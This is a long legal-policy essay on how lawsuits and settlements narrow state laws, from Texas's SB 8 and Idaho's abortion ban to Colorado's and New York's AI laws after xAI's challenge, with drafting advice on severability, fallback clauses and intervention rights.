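Texas found a way to put an unconstitutional ban into effect before the Supreme Court changed its mind. Senate Bill 8, which took effect on September 1, 2021, banned abortion once a doctor could detect cardiac activity, usually at about six weeks. Federal judges had blocked similar bans in other states by ordering officials not to enforce them. SB 8 prohibited state officials from enforcing it and left enforcement to private lawsuits, which worked as follows:

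- Almost anyone could sue a person who performed a banned abortion or helped someone get one.
- A plaintiff who won would receive at least $10,000 for each abortion, plus legal fees.
- A defendant who won could not recover legal fees.
- Winning one case did not protect a clinic from other plaintiffs.

A clinic could still argue in each case that the ban was unconstitutional. But it first had to break the law and risk paying damages for every abortion, possibly for years. Minnesota's railroads had faced a similar dilemma before Ex parte Young, but their shareholders could sue the attorney general, while the Texas clinics had no equivalent official to sue.

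In Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson, the clinics sued a state judge, a court clerk, the attorney general, medical licensing officials and an anti-abortion activist. Just before midnight on the day the law took effect, the Supreme Court refused to block it. On December 10, 2021, the Court ruled on which of these people the clinics could sue.

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that federal courts normally cannot order state judges and clerks not to hear cases, because judges and clerks do not take sides between the parties. The attorney general had no power to enforce SB 8, and the activist had sworn that he did not intend to sue. Eight justices let the case continue against the licensing officials, who seemed to have the power to discipline doctors for violating the ban. The Texas Supreme Court ended that claim in March 2022 by ruling that the officials had no such power, which left the law fully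 in force.

Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented in part, would also have let the clinics sue the clerk and the attorney general. He warned that legislatures could otherwise cancel rights that federal courts had recognized. Some people who wanted states to restrict abortion also disliked the law's design. The Week's *The Texas debacle reveals the perverse consequences of judicializing abortion* argued that states should be free to ban abortion directly, but called private enforcement of public purposes a dangerous precedent.

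SB 8 worked almost entirely through the threat of lawsuits. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin counted about half as many abortions in Texas in September 2021 as a year earlier, although hardly anyone had sued. When a San Antonio doctor announced that he had deliberately broken the law, a few people sued him. A state judge dismissed one of those cases in December 2022 because the plaintiff had not been harmed. If other Texas courts agreed, many of the threatened lawsuits would fail, but clinics had already stopped offering most abortions.

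The federal government had a better chance of stopping SB 8 because states are not immune from suits by the United States. The Justice Department sued Texas in September 2021, and a trial judge blocked the law the next month, but an appeals court let it take effect again two days later. The Supreme Court dismissed the department's case without deciding whether the federal government could bring it.

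California borrowed the idea in 2022, when it let private citizens sue makers and sellers of certain illegal guns for at least $10,000 per weapon. It also copied a Texas rule that could make people who challenged such laws pay the government's legal fees unless they won completely. A federal judge blocked California's version of that rule.

Legislators can also influence which judges hear a challenge. *Gerryshopping* (Sopko 2026) describes how legislative majorities design their state courts to protect their laws from meaningful review, even after they lose an election. In 2023, Illinois passed a law that allows constitutional challenges to state statutes to be brought in state court only in Cook and Sangamon counties. An AI company could still challenge the state's frontier AI safety law in federal court, where companies have brought most of the suits over state AI laws.

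### Idaho fixes part of its ban

Idaho responded to litigation by amending its law. Its near-total abortion ban was due to take effect on August 25, 2022. The Justice Department sued on August 2, relying on a 1986 federal law that requires hospitals receiving Medicare funds to stabilize patients in an emergency. The federal law protects patients whose health is in serious danger, while Idaho's ban made allowance only for preventing death. On August 24, Judge Lynn Winmill barred Idaho from enforcing the ban where the two laws conflicted.

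Abortion providers separately challenged the ban under the state constitution. In January 2023, the Idaho Supreme Court ruled 3–2 that the constitution contains no fundamental right to abortion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *State Court Battles Over Pro-Life Laws Have Begun*. The court also interpreted the ban narrowly. It said that a doctor could perform an abortion based on a good-faith judgment that it was necessary to prevent the patient's death, without waiting until death was certain or imminent. It also said that the ban did not cover ectopic pregnancies, which develop outside the womb and cannot survive.

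Legislators amended the ban that spring, effective July 1, 2023.

| Situation | Ban as it took effect in 2022 | After the 2023 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion to prevent the woman's death | A defense that the doctor had to prove at trial | An exception to the crime |
| Ectopic and molar pregnancies | Not expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
| Rape or incest reported to the authorities | A defense that the doctor had to prove at trial | An exception, limited to the first trimester |
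| Serious danger to health, but not to life | No exception | No exception |
| Prison term for the doctor | Two to five years | Two to five years |

The litigation probably helped cause the first two changes. Winmill had criticized the ban for exposing doctors to prosecution even when they could prove a defense, and for covering ectopic pregnancies. By excluding those pregnancies, legislators also put the state court's interpretation into the statute. Doctors were asking for clearer rules too, so lawsuits were not the only pressure. But legislators left out an exception for serious danger to health, the change that would have done most to end the federal case. They made the corrections that supporters of the ban had little reason to oppose and kept the part those supporters cared about.

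The amendment still helped Idaho in court, because the state could argue that much of the conflict had disappeared. In January 2024, the Supreme Court let Idaho enforce the whole ban while it considered the case. It dismissed the appeal that June without deciding the main question, which put Winmill's order back into effect. In an opinion that two other justices joined, Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained that Idaho's law and both sides' positions had changed since the case began.

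The federal case ended because of the 2024 election. The new Trump administration and Idaho agreed to dismiss it on March 5, 2025, which also ended Winmill's order. Expecting this, St. Luke's, a large Idaho hospital system, had filed its own suit in January. Winmill granted it a preliminary injunction later in March, but that order protected only St. Luke's and its medical staff. Idaho had kept its ban until a new administration dropped the federal challenge, much as California had done with its net neutrality law.

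### What carries over to AI laws

The sponsors of AI laws mostly have less to gain from a court fight than the sponsors of abortion bans did. Abortion opponents needed the Supreme Court to overturn a particular precedent, and only a law that violated it could give the Court the opportunity to do so. The sponsors of frontier AI safety laws have no such precedent to overturn, and a law that a judge blocks does nothing to make AI safer. No sponsor of one of these laws is known to have asked for a test case. Sponsors of AI laws should therefore be more willing than sponsors of abortion bans were to remove a legally doubtful provision, unless a court could strike it down without harming the rest of the law.

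Election deepfake laws may be closer to the pattern Black and Shay found. They are easy to explain to voters, and a legislator can benefit from voting for one even if it fails in court. California passed AB 2655 even though it was obviously open to challenge under Section 230. That is hard to reconcile with much fear of litigation, but it doesn't prove that legislators were posturing, since some may have believed the law would survive.

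The law on AI is also much less settled than abortion law was. By the 1990s, a legislator who wanted a waiting period could copy one that the Supreme Court had upheld. No federal appeals court appears to have issued a final ruling on a disclosure law for AI developers, so legislators have no approved text to copy. New York and Illinois nevertheless borrowed heavily from California's SB 53, which no court had reviewed. This suggests legislators copied it mainly because companies had accepted it and wanted uniform rules. Hinkle's results suggest that copying will increase once appeals courts rule, especially among states in the same federal circuit. For example, if the Ninth Circuit upholds California's training-data law, Washington and Oregon will have a law they can safely copy.

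The courts have not settled how the First Amendment applies to AI, and it is unclear how much that will hold states back. Patton's study suggests that unsettled law does not deter legislators much, while Moehlecke's research on tobacco rules suggests that they wait when a similar rule is in court. Both can be right if legislators worry more about a pending case that might soon settle the law than about unsettled law in general. If so, xAI's appeals could deter other states more than the general uncertainty about the First Amendment does.

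Langer and Brace's finding about the likelihood of a challenge also matters for AI laws. Groups such as Planned Parenthood and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged early abortion bans almost automatically, so legislators could count on a lawsuit. AI companies have far more money, but they sue selectively. They have to consider their relations with regulators and customers, and several leading developers have supported the laws that apply to them. A legislator drafting an AI bill should therefore ask which companies would sue over a provision, because a company's ability to pay for a case is a poor guide to whether it will bring one.

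Texas's method would be hard to use against these companies. Letting only private plaintiffs enforce an AI law would make it difficult for a company to challenge the law in advance, but companies lobby hard against private lawsuits, and legislators often drop them to get a bill passed. Both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 leave enforcement to the attorney general, which reduces companies' legal risk but also gives them someone to sue. If a chatbot had millions of users, a minimum award of $10,000 could also lead to damages so large that courts would have good reason to find them unconstitutional, as the Supreme Court did with the railroad penalties in 1908.

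## Is a law narrowed under threat a worse law?

A lawsuit can lead a state to fix a badly written law or to give up a good one. The statute ends up narrower either way, so how much text was cut is a poor guide to what the public has lost. It matters more whether the state could have kept the old provision and how well the new one does the same job.

### Why companies should be able to sue early

Without pre-enforcement suits, a company that believes a law is unconstitutional must either obey it or break it and wait for penalties. Breaking it can be too dangerous even for a company that is probably right. At Colorado's maximum of $20,000 per violation, a business whose hiring software turned away 500 people could owe $10 million if a court counted each rejection as a separate violation. Most businesses would obey rather than risk that, so a court might never decide whether the law was valid.

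Obeying an invalid law is expensive too, and the state's immunity keeps companies from recovering the cost. A large developer can afford it, but a small one may withdraw its product from the state, which also hurts customers who wanted it.

Early challenges can also expose bad drafting before it harms anyone. Colorado's new law is an example of clearer drafting, whether or not xAI's suit prompted it. The law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, a test that Holland & Knight (2026) considers more precise than the old one. Companies can check their products against the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which requires the software's output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

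### How a weak claim can win

In the earlier worked example, a state that could not enact a narrow law after losing should defend its strong law only if its chance of winning was above about 81%. A company with only a 20% chance of winning could therefore get the narrow law by threatening to sue. Most of the company's leverage comes from delay, which it can prolong by appealing.

When a state gives way like this, the public loses protection without learning whether the Constitution required that loss. The state cannot retroactively protect people from harm that occurred while a valid law was on hold, just as a company cannot recover its compliance costs.

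Challengers choose when to sue, whom to sue and sometimes where. Colorado and Minnesota each have one federal trial district, but Texas has four. The Justice Department brought its tuition case before Judge Reed O'Connor, who sits in the Wichita Falls division of one of those districts, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The choice of defendant can matter as much. In *Berger v. North Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2022), the Supreme Court warned that plaintiffs might pick the officials "most inclined to settle favorably and quickly."

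A company facing huge penalties needs a judge to decide quickly whether the law is valid, so the arguments for early challenges are sound. But they support an early ruling, and they don't give the state a reason to give up a provision that the judge would probably uphold.

### A test for telling repair from loss

Narrowing a law is more likely to repair it than to weaken it if a court would probably have struck down the provision that the state removed, and if the replacement still protects the same people from the same harm.

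| Would a court probably have struck down the old provision? | Does the replacement protect the same people from the same harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Repair |
| Yes | No | Loss that was hard to avoid |
| No | Yes | Harmless change |
| No | No | Avoidable loss |

California repaired its electric car rule in 2003 by no longer basing hybrid credits on fuel economy. The change answered the preemption claim, and carmakers could still earn the credits. The state also gave up the content reports required by its social media law, AB 587, and nothing replaced them. That loss was hard to avoid because an appeals court had already found the reports probably unconstitutional.

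The answers can change as courts rule. Utah's loss of its parental consent rule looked hard to avoid in 2024, but it looks more avoidable now that appeals courts have ruled for Ohio and Georgia.

Colorado's duty of reasonable care is a harder case. The 2024 act required companies to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact," as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI cited 303 Creative v. Elenis to argue that the act interfered with speech, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). In that 2023 case, the Supreme Court let a web designer refuse to make wedding websites for same-sex couples despite Colorado's antidiscrimination law. The precedent might help xAI protect what Grok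 writes, but it is less useful for defending a score that an employer uses privately to rank applicants.

A court would therefore probably have upheld the duty for much of the software it covered, though the Justice Department's equal protection argument makes this less certain.

The new law protects the same people, but mostly after a decision has gone against them. It gives them rights to an explanation, data correction and human review, which help if the software used the wrong salary or address. These rights help much less if the data is accurate but the software scores women lower, because the company does not have to correct scores or look for such patterns. A rejected applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, but will find it harder to prove a pattern because nobody had to check for one.

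By this test, removing the duty looks like an avoidable loss, though xAI's suit probably did not cause it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* presents the new law more favorably, as the result of several years of negotiation between supporters of consumer protection and groups worried about costs. The notices might also expose discrimination that companies' internal reviews would have missed or hidden. Nobody can compare the two laws' results, because the old one never took effect.

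New York dropped the RAISE Act's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and this change is even harder to classify. A company could have challenged the ban as vague, but courts often decide what counts as an unreasonable risk in cases about dangerous products. No court is known to have ruled on such a ban for AI models, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it would have survived a challenge.

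The published safety frameworks that replaced the ban address the same catastrophic harms, but the state cannot stop a release that a company's own framework allows. This protection is weaker on paper, though supporters of disclosure would expect a fixed standard to become outdated and protect people less well in practice. If they are wrong, New York gave up some protection, and whether it could have avoided doing so depends on whether releasing a model is speech under the First Amendment, which courts have not settled.

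### When an official agrees with the challenger

The test depends on someone having tried to defend the law, but in a friendly settlement, the official who should defend it wants the same result as the plaintiff. In the Yale Law Journal, Brewer observes that when the federal government settles a case by agreeing not to enforce part of a statute, it effectively overturns that part without Congress. A state attorney general can do the same to part of a state law without the legislature.

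*Consent of the Governed or Consent of the Government* (Morley, 2014) argues that federal courts should not approve consent judgments, which it calls consent decrees. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, and Morley argues that the dispute ends once both sides want the same order. Morley also objects that officials can use a decree to bind their successors to a policy without any court finding that the law requires it.

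One of Morley's examples concerns federal land in Utah. In 1996, the Interior Department ordered an inventory of 5.7 million acres to see which areas were wilderness. It later extended wilderness protections to similar land, and Utah sued. Environmental groups asked to join the case to defend the policy. The next day, Utah and the department, by then under a new president, proposed a consent decree declaring that the department had no authority to conduct new inventories. The judge approved it. Morley argues that Utah got more from the decree than the court could have ordered on its own.

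Morley wants governments to sign ordinary settlement agreements instead of consent decrees. These agreements are contracts, and courts generally will not force a government to carry out a contract that gives away its future powers. If judges keep approving consent decrees, Morley wants them to require proof that the plaintiff has a valid claim and that the law requires the order. Under that standard, a judge would have had to examine the preemption claim against Texas's tuition law before signing the judgment.

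The students, college and advocacy groups that tried to defend the Texas law lost their appeal in July 2026. Two of the three Fifth Circuit judges held in *United States v. Texas* (2026) that letting them join the case would be futile, because federal law clearly preempted the Texas law. In September the full court refused to rehear the case. The defenders did get an appellate ruling on the main legal question, but more than a year after the law had ended.

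Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez dissented, noting that a Justice Department official said the department and Texas had talked before the suit. She would have sent the case back to determine whether there had been a real dispute. She discussed two Supreme Court cases, INS v. Chadha and United States v. Windsor, in which the federal government agreed that a law was unconstitutional but kept enforcing it until the courts ruled. An attorney general who doubts that a state AI law is constitutional could also keep enforcing it until a court rules, which would preserve the dispute.

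A quick settlement can be justified. Swift (2022), in *A State's Power to Enter into a Consent Decree*, imagines an experienced attorney general who negotiates because she expects to lose a prisoners' lawsuit. Fighting such a case would waste public money and prolong the harm to the prisoners. But an attorney general who dislikes a law can give the same explanation for abandoning it.

### Who else can defend the law

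In 2022, the Supreme Court twice made it easier for other state officials to step in and defend a state's law. Cameron v. EMW Women's Surgical Center concerned a Kentucky law restricting a common method of second-trimester abortion. After the state lost on appeal, its health secretary, an appointee of the new Democratic governor, decided not to continue the defense. The Republican attorney general, Daniel Cameron, asked to take over two days later, according to Howe's *Justices allow Kentucky's attorney general to take over legal defense*. The Court ruled 8 to 1 that he could. The National Association of Attorneys General notes that the majority stressed a state's right to let several officials defend its laws.

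In a brief published by the Texas Attorney General, lawyers supporting Kentucky objected to letting the "unilateral capitulation of a single official" decide whether a law survives, though in 2025 the Texas Attorney General's office gave up defending the state's tuition law in a day.

Berger shows how a halfhearted defense can hurt a law's chances in court. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued over a 2018 North Carolina law requiring voters to show photo identification. The governor had vetoed the law and appointed the election board that was defending it. The board's lawyer, the state's attorney general, had opposed an earlier identification law. The NAACP submitted five expert reports, and the board answered with one affidavit from its own director. The board also did not object that the NAACP had waited nine months to ask for an injunction. Minnesota twice defeated xAI before a trial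 judge by objecting to a much shorter delay.

The judge blocked the law, and the board did not ask for the injunction to be put on hold, so the state could not enforce the law in its March 2020 primary. An appeals court later unanimously reversed the injunction. The Supreme Court held that the legislature's leaders could join the case because a state statute authorized them to defend state laws.

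These rulings mainly help officials whom state law authorizes to act, as the outcome for the students in Texas shows. The officials must also act in time, which is difficult if a judge ends the law within hours. Legislators who join a case can defend a law but cannot enforce it. If Colorado's legislative leaders had joined xAI's case, they could have opposed the pause but not made the attorney general open an investigation.

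### What legislators can do before anyone sues

**Severability.** Courts do not always follow severability clauses. Under the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood, a court should save the valid part of a statute unless the legislature would have preferred to lose all of it (Gans, 2012). Judges can disagree sharply about this. In 2012, four justices wanted to strike down the entire Affordable Care Act because they thought its requirement to buy health insurance was unconstitutional (Fish, 2015, *Severability as Conditionality*).

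A severability clause also cannot separate provisions that depend on each other. Defenders of Texas's tuition law asked the Fifth Circuit to remove the residence requirement and keep the requirement to graduate from a Texas high school. The majority refused because that would have created a broader benefit than legislators had passed. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving each duty its own definitions, but this gives companies a longer bill to read.

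Legislators can write a second, narrower version of a provision, to take effect if a court blocks the first. *Severability First Principles* (Baude 2023) discusses this kind of fallback law, along with the less reliable method of guessing what Congress would have wanted. No state AI law is known to include a fallback of this kind.

In the worked example, being able to enact the narrow law after losing raised the value of defending the strong one to 65.4. An automatic fallback would also keep the narrow law in force while the case continued. That avoids a loss of 12 points from delay, which is 20% of the narrow law's value, so defending is worth 77.4, compared with 60 for narrowing the law at the start. This calculation assumes that nobody challenges the fallback.

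The fallback clause is hard to draft. After Trump v. CASA, an injunction may protect only the company that sued, so the narrow version should apply only to companies that the injunction covers. The clause should also cover non-enforcement agreements, because otherwise an attorney general could promise not to enforce either version. The political risk may be greater than the drafting problem. Lobbyists will ask why the legislature doesn't just pass the narrow version, and a company can cite the fallback as evidence that legislators doubted the main one.

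xAI complained that Colorado's 2024 act contained no legislative findings showing that algorithmic discrimination existed, according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. Findings can help a state prove that it is addressing a real problem and explain why a milder rule would not work. They take little effort to write, but judges do not have to accept them, and they add little without evidence. Honest findings can also help a law's challengers, and the California committee's remark about disagreement among experts might do so.

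**The right to intervene.** A legislature can authorize its leaders to defend state laws, as North Carolina's did. It then has to pay for more lawyers, who may contradict the attorney general in front of the judge. Future leaders may also dislike the law. In Cameron, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that letting new officials reverse their predecessors' decisions in court would make those decisions harder to rely on.

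**Limits on settlements.** Some legislatures strictly limit when state agencies can agree to consent decrees, according to the National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients. A state could require its attorney general to notify legislative leaders 30 days before agreeing to end a law. That would give them time to intervene, but it would also slow settlements in cases the state deserves to lose.

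A pause in enforcement does less damage if it has an end date, covers only the company that sued and lets the state penalize violations that occur during the pause. The order that Colorado's federal district court approved in April 2026 has no calendar end date, so other businesses don't know when the pause will end. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the new law's starting date as January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it.

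A company has little reason to accept a pause if the state can later penalize what it did during the pause. One compromise is to excuse violations only until a fixed date, which gives the company a reason to seek a quick ruling. A state that insists on such terms may fail to reach an agreement and have to defend its law immediately, as Minnesota did with its nudification ban.
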